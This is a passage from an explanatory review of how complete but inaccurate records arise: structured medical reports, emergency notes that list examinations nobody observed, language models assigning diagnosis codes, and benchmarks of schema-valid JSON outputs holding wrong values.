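The hospital also taught its radiologists the ten signs just before the template came into use, so the teaching may explain some of the improvement. Ederveen and colleagues add that surgeons may have relied more on the clearer reports when deciding whether to operate. If so, the template also influenced which patients had the operation that would confirm or refute the report.

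Structure can also remove errors when software takes over part of the work. Radiologists rate thyroid nodules with a points system called TI-RADS. They score several features, add up the points, and read off a risk level and a recommendation. In *Automated Structured Reporting for Thyroid Ultrasound* (Wildman-Tobriner, Ngo and colleagues, 2020), four radiologists reported on 20 ultrasound scans with each of four templates. Errors appeared in 27.5% of the free-text reports, 28.8% of those with minimal structure and 18.8% of those with full structure. When software added the points and inserted the recommendation, there were none in 80 reports. But these were errors in applying the points system. If a radiologist misjudges a nodule's features, the software will still use the wrong points to produce the total and the recommendation.

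Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a randomised study, *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*. They assigned 128 doctors on an ultrasound course to write reports in free text or with a template. Each doctor received two of ten prepared cases, with images and a patient history. Two specialists scored the reports against an expert's master report. Mean completeness was 72.4% with the template and 20.5% with free text, and mean accuracy was 77.3% with the template and 12.5% with free text.

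The accuracy score gave points for each item in the master report that a doctor described correctly, including normal anatomy, so a doctor who identified the tumour but did not mention the healthy thyroid lost points. The free-text group's score of 12.5% therefore does not mean that seven-eighths of what they wrote was false. Doctors were also told to report any structure missing from the images as unremarkable, which is easier with a list of structures on the screen. Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may favour the template and does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

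The correlations also suggest that completeness is a poor predictor of accuracy among reports of the same format. Across all the reports, the two scores correlated strongly (r = 0.85), but mainly because template reports scored high on both and free-text reports scored low on both. The correlation was only 0.30 among the template reports and 0.02 among the free-text reports.

### Synoptic reports in pathology

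Studies of synoptic pathology reports tend to count how many fields are filled in. A Dutch national study, *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, found that 56.4% of 1,148 narrative reports were complete, compared with 97.0% of 1,311 synoptic ones. In *Establishing Synoptic Cancer Pathology Reporting in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, all 724 reports from a Nicaraguan hospital had every required item in the right order.

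These are large gains for the doctors who use the reports, since an oncologist can't plan treatment around a tumour margin that nobody recorded. But the completeness percentages would be the same if some of the values were wrong. Suppose a synoptic report on a colon cancer lists 14 lymph nodes examined and none with tumour, and a second pathologist then finds tumour in one of them. The report was 100% complete both before and after the correction, which could decide whether the patient is offered chemotherapy.

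Someone has to look at the slides again to measure such errors. For scans taken before cancer surgery, researchers can instead compare the report with what the pathologist later finds in the removed tissue. *Impact of a Structured MRI Reporting Template*, an audit of rectal cancer reports, found that mean completeness rose from 58.6% to 91.3% with a template. It did not compare the reports with pathology findings, so it did not measure how often the radiologists had judged the tumour's spread correctly.

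### Examinations that observers did not see

Emergency doctors' notes have two sections that are easy to fill with ready-made text. The review of systems lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, by body system, and the physical examination lists what the doctor examined. From 1995, CMS tied payment to what doctors documented, which gave them a reason to write more in both sections.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared such notes with what the doctors did. Trained observers followed emergency medicine residents at two hospitals, recorded the conversations and noted each step of the examination. The residents believed the study was about how they used their time. When they learned its real purpose, three of the 12 withdrew, leaving nine residents and 180 patient visits.

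The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 body systems (38.5%) in the review of systems. Much of the shortfall comes from 97 notes in which the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which Berdahl and colleagues counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that stock phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. For the physical examination, the researchers counted only entries that implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs. Observers saw the action for 760 of these 1,429 entries (53.2%).

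The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region had no support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Doctors seem to have examined the parts of the body relevant to the complaint and let the notes include examinations of other parts that they hadn't done.

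Some of these entries may have had a basis that the study missed, because a supervising physician also signed each note and may have examined the patient when no observer was present. Most of the unexamined ears were presumably healthy, so "ears normal" was often true of the patient. It was still a content error, because the entry implies that somebody looked. The next doctor may decide not to look again, and an auditor who has only the note would find the entry fully documented.

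### How wrong values get into a complete form

A report template prefilled with normal findings is complete before anyone has looked at the patient. The chest X-ray template in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) initially set every finding to "none" or "normal". A completeness check can't distinguish a "none" that the radiologist considered from one left at the default.

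Khoobi and colleagues had eight residents and medical students report on the same 35 X-rays in free text, with this template, and with a version that an image-reading AI had filled in. They measured how well the reports agreed with the majority of six expert radiologists, using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The template cut the average time per X-ray from 88 to 37 seconds, while agreement stayed about the same (0.58 for free text, 0.60 for the template). With the AI's entries, agreement rose to 0.71 and the time fell to 25 seconds. Everyone used the three formats in that order, so practice may have contributed to these improvements.

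The AI alone scored 0.81, so its entries were usually a better starting point than "none". The readers lowered the score by changing some of them. The form would have been just as complete if the AI's entries had been inaccurate.

Eye tracking also showed that readers using either template concentrated on the regions its fields covered and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. The study's template had no field for a collapsed lung or a bone abnormality, and the accuracy score covered only findings with a field, so a missed rib fracture would not have lowered the score. However, Khoobi and colleagues found no sign that the template drew readers' eyes away from the image. Readers spent less than half as long looking at the report as they had with free text.

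Required fields cause trouble when no option fits or the doctor doesn't know the answer. Leaving a field blank lowers the completeness score but is safer than guessing. New York State asks emergency departments to record each admitted patient's employment status and, where it applies, how the patient commutes. Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningless Use*, argue that doctors will be more likely to ignore such a request or enter something incorrect to get through the fields quickly. *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports* found 98% completeness for required items in colon and lung cancer reports. It describes some gaps as inevitable, because it's often unreasonable to block a report when the pathologist cannot answer one question.

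Text copied from an earlier note causes a different problem, because it was usually true when someone wrote it. Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's drain after Monday's note. If a doctor copies that note on Tuesday and forgets to delete "drain in place", the new note is complete and plausible but wrong about the drain.

### Letting a language model fill the form

A radiologist could avoid the menus by dictating freely and having a language model fill in the template afterwards. The model would then transfer the known findings into fields, the step at which Johnson's residents lost information. A review by Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology*, calls these models promising for a format that radiologists have been slow to adopt.

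Ordinary software can reliably fill in a report template when the input is already structured. In *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, a program copied the output of an image-reading AI into a template, and all 294 findings from 60 chest X-rays arrived correctly. That result measures the accuracy of the copying, not whether the AI had read the X-rays correctly. A language model has a harder task because it must interpret prose, which often omits information that the template has a field for.

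Suppose a radiologist dictates, "A 2 cm nodule in the right upper lobe. No pleural effusion." The template has four required fields, for the nodule's size in millimetres, its location, pleural effusion and lymph nodes. The model fills them in with "2", "right upper lobe", "none" and "not enlarged".

Every field has a value of the right type, so the output passes the form check, but the dictation supports only two of the four values. The nodule is 20 millimetres across, and the radiologist said nothing about lymph nodes. A study that reports only how many outputs fit the template would count this one as a success. The output's field accuracy would be 50%, which does not distinguish the misconverted size from the invented lymph node finding.

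A rule that compares the reported size with the dictated measurement could catch the first error. The second error arises because the template requires an answer that the dictation does not contain, so the template needs a "not stated" option and the model has to use it.

Researchers will miss the invented value if they score the output against the scan and the lymph nodes happen to be normal, because "not enlarged" then counts as correct. Scoring the output against the dictation counts it as an error and is the better test of a model that has never seen the scan.

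## When a language model outputs only real diagnosis codes, are they the right ones?

A field for diagnosis codes is easier to check than a radiology template because software can restrict it to codes on the official list, but many of the codes entered can still be wrong. In a July 2026 test of a system that could return only billable codes, 43% of the codes it gave for hospital stays were wrong, and it missed 51% of the codes in the answer key.

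A language model can get a code wrong in four ways. It can invent one. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) gives the example of Z99.999W, which has the format of an ICD-10-CM code but is not on the list. It can attach a real code to a description that means something else. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that correctly described pain in the left knee but wrote M25.561, the code for the right knee. It can give a real code for a condition that the note does not support. In the same study, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and coded the patient as diabetic. Finally, it can leave out a code that belongs in the record.

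Of these four errors, a terminology check stops only the invented code. If it uses the current list of billable codes, it also stops retired codes and codes that are too general for billing. A program could catch the knee error without the patient's note by looking up M25.561 and comparing the official description with the model's. A terminology check doesn't make that comparison, which is possible only if the model has written a description. A person or program has to read the note to find an unsupported or missing code.

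### Turning a known diagnosis into a code

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested whether models could give the right diagnosis code from its description alone, with no patient note to interpret. They gave several models the descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes that a New York health system had used in one year and asked for each code. GPT-4 did best, giving the exact code 33.9% of the time.

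Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that did not exist, 12.7% were real codes too general for billing, and 68.8% were billable codes for something else. A terminology check would have stopped fewer than a third of the errors, and only about 43% of the answers that passed would have been right.

The test gave rare codes the same weight as common ones, and half of the codes had occurred nine times or fewer in the year. On 200 codes drawn in proportion to their use, GPT-4 got 75.5% right, which is probably closer to what a hospital would see. Its wrong codes most often matched only the first three characters of the right one, so it tended to identify the right family of diseases but the wrong variant. Soroush and colleagues attribute this partly to language models processing text in fragments that ignore the structure of a code.

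Those models date from 2023, but the problem has persisted. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) tested a model that could question a program containing the correct diagnoses. The program would describe the diagnoses but not reveal their codes. Even with no limit on questions, the model scored only 44 out of 100 on one set of synthetic cases, because it repeatedly matched correct descriptions to wrong, neighbouring codes. A system that looked the codes up in an index of descriptions did better.

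In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that gives each clinical concept a numeric code. They marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked three models to code them. Depending on the model, 14% to 19% of the answers were not in the US edition of the vocabulary. Of the answers that were in that edition, GPT-5.2 got 35% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 48% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 52%.

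The invented codes were easy to spot because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a checksum calculated from the others. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong last digit. Some of GPT-5.2's errors were codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and measurements. The model once gave MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, a code for the maximum dimension of a tumour.

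Born and colleagues also tried a version in which the model picked out the phrases, a search program found five SNOMED CT concepts with similar names for each phrase, and the model chose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared, but only 16% to 20% of the codes were right. If the correct concept is not among the five, a model that has to choose one will choose a wrong one. Born and colleagues did not try to tune the search, so a better search might produce much better results.

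The accuracy figures deserve some caution, because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells coding software and used that software to make much of the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their product. A rival model could lose points for choosing a slightly broader concept than the product did. The share of invented codes doesn't depend on the key, because the official list shows whether a code exists.

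### Coding a whole note

A coder also has to decide which conditions in a note to code. *Extracting International Classification of Diseases Codes from Clinical Documentation* (Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 50 inpatient notes that a human coder had also coded. The coder found 165 different codes, while the models returned between 221 and 658. GPT-4 agreed with the coder most often, at 15.2%. On the primary diagnosis alone, Claude 3 did best, at 26%.

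The researchers examined a tenth of the material to find the causes of the discrepancies. In that sample, 60% of GPT-4's discrepancies were codes for diagnoses that no provider had confirmed. Avoiding this error is difficult because inpatient coders may report a "probable" diagnosis only if it still stands at discharge, so they have to track each suspected diagnosis through the stay. Other models more often invented codes, chose vague ones, or coded a symptom when the note already named its cause. The study had only one human coder, so some of the discrepancies may be the coder's mistakes.

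Meditron3-70B, an openly available language model trained on medical text, did no better. In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues asked it for SNOMED CT and ICD-10 codes for 200 invented emergency department cases. Two physicians and three nurses rated the answers on a five-point scale. They gave four or five points to 76% of the answers for understanding the question and 86% for awareness of context, but to only 2% for relevance and completeness. These ratings are opinions about whole answers, so the 2% is not the share of correct codes. The cases also described patients before admission, when a final diagnosis may not have been made. Still, the ratings suggest that a model can appear to understand a case and produce poor codes for it.

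Yuan and colleagues tested language models on outpatient notes that two experts had coded. With a simple prompt, the best model scored 43.0 out of 100 when only exact codes counted, and 53.8 when the researchers ignored differences in the last two levels of the classification. Near misses, such as a code for the wrong knee, therefore explain about a fifth of that model's shortfall. The researchers also had models choose again among codes related to their first answers, which helped weaker models more than strong ones.

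### A system that returns only billable codes

Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) describe the July 2026 system in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*. ICD-10-CM is a tree, with broad chapters at the top and billable codes at the bottom. A program shows the model the chapters, and the model picks those that the note supports. The program then shows the next level under each choice, and so on down to the billable codes. It rejects any answer that is not among the options currently shown.

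Researchers trained a small language model to output only real diagnosis codes and tested it on 1,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Its micro-F1 was 0.709 on the 50 most common codes and 0.527 on a list of 15,761 codes.

Precision is the share of returned codes that are right, and recall is the share of codes in the key that the system returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of right codes divided by the sum of the number returned and the number in the key.

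Suppose 100 patients each need one code. Ninety have hypertension and ten have Addison's disease, a rare hormone disorder. A system codes most of the hypertension patients correctly but confuses the two diseases in the other cases.

| Code | In the key | Returned | Right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I10, hypertension | 90 | 90 | 81 | 0.90 |
| E27.1, Addison's disease | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both, counted together | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0.82 |

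Micro-F1 pools all the codes before calculating the score, which gives 0.82. Macro-F1 scores each code separately and averages the results, which gives 0.50. A billing department might care mostly about the first number, but a researcher looking for patients with Addison's disease should care about the second, because the system finds one in ten of those patients.

Singh and colleagues' system had a macro-F1 of 0.256 on the list of 15,761 codes, down from 0.651 on the 50 common codes. The system had seen few or no training examples of many rare codes. It usually found the right chapter, with recall of about 0.8, but recall fell at each level down the tree, to 0.49 for the billable codes.

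On average, the key has 13.2 codes per stay on the full list. The system returned about 11.5, of which 6.5 were right and 5 were wrong but would pass a terminology check. It missed the other 6.7 codes in the key.

Testing on a short code list makes a system look more accurate because the answer key is shortened too. When the list has only 50 codes, the researchers delete every other code from the answer key, which leaves 5.3 per stay, so the system isn't penalized for missing the rest. Its recall on those 50 codes was 0.70, but the codes it found were only about 28% of all the codes the patients had. The short list also removes most of the similar codes that a system could confuse with the right one, and it keeps the codes with the most training examples. Even the long list covers only the codes that occur in the Boston data, about a fifth of the 74,719 on the official list.

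PLM-ICD, an older kind of program, shows the same drop, even though it cannot invent codes because it scores every code on a fixed list. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on an earlier version of the Boston data. Its micro-F1 fell from 0.681 on 50 codes to 0.597 on the full list, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.635 to 0.283.

Wang and colleagues also removed malformed and invalid codes from the language models' answers before scoring them, which is effectively a terminology check. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model still had a micro-F1 of only 0.10 on the 50 common codes. About half of the codes it returned were right, but it found only 5.5% of the codes in the answer key, and filtering can't add the missing ones.

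Training on coded notes helps a lot. Wang and colleagues found that it made small language models competitive with the older programs. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), training raised F1 for exact codes from 0.180 to 0.704 on synthetic notes, which may be tidier than real ones. The trained model scored 0.864 when only the broad category had to match, and 0.629 when it also had to locate the supporting evidence. *CPTCoder* (2026), a system for procedure codes, scored 0.61 on notes from the Boston data and 0.51 on records from another hospital, which included a type of report outside its training data.

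### The latest models

The broadest recent comparison is Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a public ranking of 107 models, last updated on 29 October. It uses the records of 2,755 hospital stays, including progress and consultation notes as well as discharge summaries. Two certified coders coded each stay independently, then settled their differences. Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (59.06%) and Gemini 4 Argon (58.80%).

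*Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the best score in February was 55.92%, so the record has risen by almost eight points in eight months. But newer models are not reliably better at this task. The later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.80%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.49%, below GPT-5.1. It isn't clear why. Krishnan also reports scores of 85–88% for leading models writing visit notes from conversations, though the two tests use different scoring methods.

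Most of the errors in MedCode are missing codes. Vals AI found that even the best models do poorly when only the broad category has to match, because they have usually missed the diagnosis. Its breakdown sorts the expected codes into correct, mismatched and missing, so it doesn't count wrong extra codes. A model that lists every plausible diagnosis may therefore be penalized little or not at all.

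*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) counts the wrong codes as well as the right ones returned by AI agents that work through a record in several steps. Claude Opus 4.6 returned 1,026 right codes and 770 wrong ones, so 57% of its codes were right. The share was 50% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for Kimi K2.5, which returned 1,753 wrong codes. Kimi K2.5 found almost as many right codes as Claude Opus 4.6, so the two would score about the same on a test that counted only right codes.

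### Is the answer key right?

Some of the codes counted as wrong may be right. The MIMIC-IV answer key consists of the codes the hospital billed, which Singh and colleagues describe as incomplete. They conclude that their precision figures are a lower bound, because a model may return a valid code that the hospital didn't bill. Human coders also disagree, as in the Malaysian recoding studies.

The answer key can also contain codes that the note doesn't support. In one of Singh and colleagues' cases, the key lists hypertension and E78.5, the code for high blood lipids. Their system returned only hypertension and so missed half of the key. But the note doesn't mention a lipid disorder, so a careful human coder would also have left out E78.5.

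In another case, from *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Claude Opus 4.6 coded obstructive sleep apnoea, which was listed in the patient's past medical history. The annotators had left it out because nobody actively managed it during the stay, but the paper calls the model's reasoning defensible under the conventions for inpatient coding.

An answer key can itself fail a terminology check. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* cites a model's answer for low back pain, M54.50, as an example of a close but wrong code, because the key has M54.5. But M54.5 has been invalid since October 2021, when the US code list split it into longer codes, including M54.50, which is still valid.

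In *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan tried to clean the answer key. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 review 10,000 discharge notes and their codes. For each code, the model judged whether the note supported it, quoted the evidence, and suggested a better code where it found one. The researchers made one new key by deleting the unsupported codes, and another by also replacing some of the remaining codes with the model's suggestions. They then trained and tested six coding systems, including PLM-ICD, separately on the original key and on each new one.

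All six systems had a higher micro-F1 with the first new key. Compared with the original key, the replacements raised scores for two systems and lowered them for two of the simplest. Abu Dayeh and colleagues conclude that existing systems perform better than earlier tests had suggested.

The experiment doesn't establish this, though it may well be true. The researchers left checking the model's judgements by hand to future work, so the model may have overlooked support for some of the deleted codes. Deleting codes without an explicit quotation also tends to remove those that require inference, which would make the test easier even if every deleted code had been correct. The researchers retrained each system for each key, so the results don't show how a system trained on the original codes would score against the cleaned ones. The sample included only notes with five to ten codes, fewer than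 the average of 13.2 in Singh and colleagues' data.

A code may also be based on records outside the note. Abu Dayeh and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer code for a patient whose note mentions only an oncology follow-up and a planned tumour board discussion. They acknowledge that the diagnosis may have been made elsewhere. It is unfair to expect a model to infer lung cancer from that note, but the code may be correct, and a hospital that relied on the model would omit it.

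Deleting codes from an answer key doesn't add the ones the hospital forgot to bill, so a model that finds them will still lose points. The MedCode key is less open to these objections because its coders worked from patients' records rather than old bills, but the best model still fell 36 points short of it.

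## How often do language models fill a valid structure with wrong values?

Models also put wrong values into valid structures when the document they are given contains the answer and they don't need to know a code list. How often this happens depends heavily on the task and the scoring. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the answer key on 97% of fields in a test with one-page government forms and on 24% in a test with meeting transcripts.

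### What constrained decoding guarantees

In constrained decoding, software first turns the schema into a grammar. The language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software sets that probability to zero for any token that would break the grammar. The model then picks from the tokens that remain.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a 30-minute meeting, and the schema has a field called `duration_minutes` that must hold an integer of at least 1. At that field, the software enforcing the schema blocks letters, quotation marks and a leading zero but allows every digit from 1 to 9. The model can then write 30 or 180, because both fit. The software built its grammar from the schema, which is the same for every request, so nothing in the grammar favours 30.

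The method can also interfere with the model's answer. If the model is about to write "half an hour", the software blocks those words, and the model has to continue with a digit whether or not it has worked out the number.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 5,324 tasks in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. (They are a different team from the Singh and colleagues who built the diagnosis coding system.) Each task has a source, a question, a schema and an answer key. The source is a set of Wikipedia passages in 5,000 tasks, a PDF document in 209 and a recorded meeting in 115. The models received every source as text, including careful human transcripts of the meetings, so speech recognition mistakes can't explain their errors.

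The benchmark has seven metrics. In the paper's worked example, the answer key lists the film director Hal Ashby as "American" and not alive, and a model returns the same record except that it gives his nationality as "United States".

| Metric | What it measures | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | Whether the output parses and fits the schema | 1 |
| Path recall | Share of the key's fields that the output contains | 1 |
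| Structure coverage | F1 of the output's fields against the key's fields | 1 |
| Type safety | Share of values that have the right type | 1 |
| Value accuracy | Share of the key's fields with exactly the right value | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | Average word overlap with the key's values | 0.67 |
| Perfect response | Whether the whole output equals the key | 0 |

Value accuracy is the main metric. If K is the set of fields in the key, then

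value accuracy = |{p ∈ K : output(p) = key(p)}| / |K|

The example has three fields and two exact matches, which gives 2/3.

| Source | Best value accuracy | JSON pass rate of that model | Best rate of perfect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Images | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Audio | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | at most 0.9% |

On text, GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema in 99.97% of tasks, but only 48.6% of them matched the answer key completely. Schema compliance was lower for other media, ranging from 75% to 99.5% on images and from 54% to 99% on audio.

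These failures of form also lower the value scores, because an output that doesn't fit the schema gets zero for all its values. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) calls this a "binary schema gate". Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the accuracy among outputs that passed. GPT-OSS-20B came last on text with 69.3%, but its valid outputs were right on about 81% of fields, close to GPT-5.4's 83%. Gemma-4-31B led on images, but its valid outputs were right on about 68% of fields, against 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Gemini may have passed mainly on the easier documents.

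Singh and colleagues report that 17–31% of values in the text tasks were incorrect despite valid structure. After the same correction, the range is about 15–24%. This still somewhat overestimates the share of wrong values, because a valid output with too many or too few fields could also score zero for everything.

### Right answers that exact matching marks wrong

An exact-match failure such as "United States" for "American" would not mislead anyone. The paper's appendix lists, in two groups, seven outputs that passed the schema but failed exact matching.

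Four cases are classed as real errors. In one, people at a meeting described a target market aged 15 to 35, and the model wrote "25 to 35". In another, a model turned a "country music artist" into an "American country music artist", although the source didn't mention his nationality. In the third, "around 30 minutes" became "a bit more than real time", which loses the figure. The fourth shortened "ISITEK Project" to "ISITEK", which many users would accept.

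The other three are formatting differences. One model left the prefix "ISBN:" off a book number, and one wrote "First of December" for "December 1st". The last shortened the description of a 1-to-7 rating scale, which also removed the explanation of what 1 and 7 mean.

The researchers chose these seven as illustrations and did not count how many mismatches belong to each group, so the benchmark doesn't establish how many of the values marked wrong were actually wrong.

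Faithfulness, the more lenient metric, doesn't settle the question either. It gives partial credit for shared words, so it can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. For example, "25 to 35" scores 0.57 against "15 to 35 years", while "First of December" scores only 0.40 against "December 1st".

Two other features of the test lower the scores. List order counts, so a model that names the right two directors in the wrong order gets no credit for either. Some fields also call for free text. The schema for the question about Hal Ashby, for example, requires a "reasoning" field, which two careful people would word differently. This problem is probably worst for the meetings, where the questions ask about decisions and action items, so the 23.7% is weak evidence about how often models misreport a meeting.

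Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, on the grounds that the answers were already in the source. But reasoning might well have helped, because many of the text questions require a model to combine facts from two passages.

The researchers' company, JigsawStack, makes one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, which is designed for structured extraction and came sixth overall. The company may benefit from the message that general models are unreliable at this work, but its own model had about as many mismatches as the leaders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an advantage under exact matching because it drafted the answer key for the text tasks, which human reviewers then accepted or edited.

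### A 30-minute meeting booked for three hours

The calendar example above comes from an experiment in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026). Ray gave 200 meeting requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which had to return a calendar entry as JSON for each. One condition relied on the prompt alone to get JSON, while the other used constrained decoding to enforce the schema.

One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. With the schema enforced, the model returned an entry with the right date, time, person and topic, but the wrong length:

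`{"tool": "create_calendar_event", "arguments": {..., "duration_minutes": 180, "attendee": "Leo", ...}}`

A calendar program would accept this and block out three hours.

| | Prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 183 (91.5%) | 96 (48.0%) |
| Only the duration is wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic is wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields are wrong | 2 | 2 |

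Both versions would get a perfect score on a form check. All 104 failures with the enforced schema include a wrong duration. This looks more like a problem with one field in one model than a general loss of capability, which would probably have produced more wrong dates and names too.

Ray also tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that was both valid and correct hardly changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Almost every wrong output now passed the form check, whereas without the schema any parser would have rejected more than a third of the outputs, and a program could have tried again or asked a person.

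The effect differed between models. Enforcing the schema made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate, because the model formatted its answers badly without it. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model in the study, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, so the results can't be applied to the much larger models that most companies use through a provider.

Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and then putting the answer into the schema. In the calendar task this removed the loss, but only because the second step copied the prompt-only answers into the required object unchanged. A smaller experiment with four models provides better evidence. Solving first and formatting afterwards gave 40.7% correct answers, against 26.8% with the schema enforced from the start, and every output still fitted the schema.

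### Does the constraint cause the errors?

The calendar result is odd because the constraint changed many of the prompt-only entries, even though all 200 already fitted the schema. If the software blocks only tokens that break the schema, and the model always picks the most probable token that remains, an output that already fits should come out unchanged, because there is nothing to block.

So either something else differed between the two conditions, or the software blocked more than the schema required, for instance by allowing only one order of fields or one style of spacing. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but he found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when he enforced the same schema with different software, which suggests that such details matter.

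*Constrained Decoding* (2026) states the general argument as a theorem that constrained decoding does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Experimental results conflict. *The Format Tax* (2026) found little difference between constrained and unconstrained decoding with the same prompt, and concluded that most of the accuracy loss comes from asking for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

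Singh and colleagues compared the two conditions for three larger models on the meeting transcripts. Enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Most of the gains came from more outputs passing the schema, not from better values, but for GPT-5.4 the pass rate fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the software, so developers need to test their own tasks with and without an enforced schema. But none of these studies suggests that enforcing a schema will fix most wrong values.

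*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models on turning emails, such as sick notes and support requests, into JSON, and compared five ways of asking. One way was to put the schema and an example in the prompt. When the researchers also enforced the schema, failed outputs fell from 1,597 to 18, but mistakes, mostly wrong values, rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

Part of that rise comes from how errors were counted, because an output that doesn't parse can't be counted as having wrong values. But the number of completely correct outputs also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, even though almost 1,600 more outputs could be parsed. GPT-4o, included for reference, had errors in 473 of its 995 outputs without enforcement and 555 with it.

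### Invoices, orders and values in the wrong place

Shapiro and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini through six software packages on five business tasks. Automatic scoring flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid outputs (54%) that extracted data from invoices and complaints, and 370 of 609 answers (61%) to questions about company policy. It flagged only 9 of 737 report summaries (1%).

The program flagged any output that scored below 0.99 out of 1, so a single wrong field could be enough, and no human has reviewed the flags. These figures are therefore not error rates. With the two best packages, the average extraction score was about 0.92, so most fields were right. The low figure for summaries may partly reflect a lenient scorer, since an invoice number is easier to check than a paragraph.

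The benchmark's high rate of schema failures should also be treated with some caution. The plainest package produced valid output in exactly a third of runs on three of the five tasks, but in every run of a smaller follow-up. This suggests a technical fault more than a weakness of the model.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders. GPT-OSS 120B's outputs always fitted the schema, and it got 83.0% of cases right when the format was specified only in the prompt and 81.3% when software enforced it. Enforcement raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid outputs from 68.7% to 100%, but only 36.0% of its cases were right. Gemma-2-2B was the extreme case, with 100% of its outputs valid and 2.0% right.

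A correct value can also be in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), models had to arrange many records in a nested structure. Gemma 12B's outputs contained 97.2% of the required values but had only 53.4% in the right position. Models made few such errors with 16 records and many more with 32.

Suppose a model copies two patients' laboratory results and swaps their potassium levels. A program that only searched the source for each value would find both numbers and report no problem. To catch the error, it would also have to check which patient each number belongs to.

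### When form fails first

Producing valid structure is the easy part in all these results, but it is not easy with very large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 35 long or complicated PDF documents, including loan agreements, research papers and company financial reports. Only 107 of 210 attempts (51%) produced valid JSON. No attempt did so for the financial reports, whose schema has 369 fields.

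Across all documents, the models got 4.6% of fields right. That figure includes the financial reports, which account for 84% of the fields and all scored zero because their outputs were not valid. Among valid outputs, the models got 72.9% of fields right, though these came mostly from the easier documents.

Many of the failures had little to do with how well the models read the documents. In 41 cases the models returned nothing, in 31 they put a comma where JSON doesn't allow it, and in another 20 the document exceeded the provider's 100-page limit.

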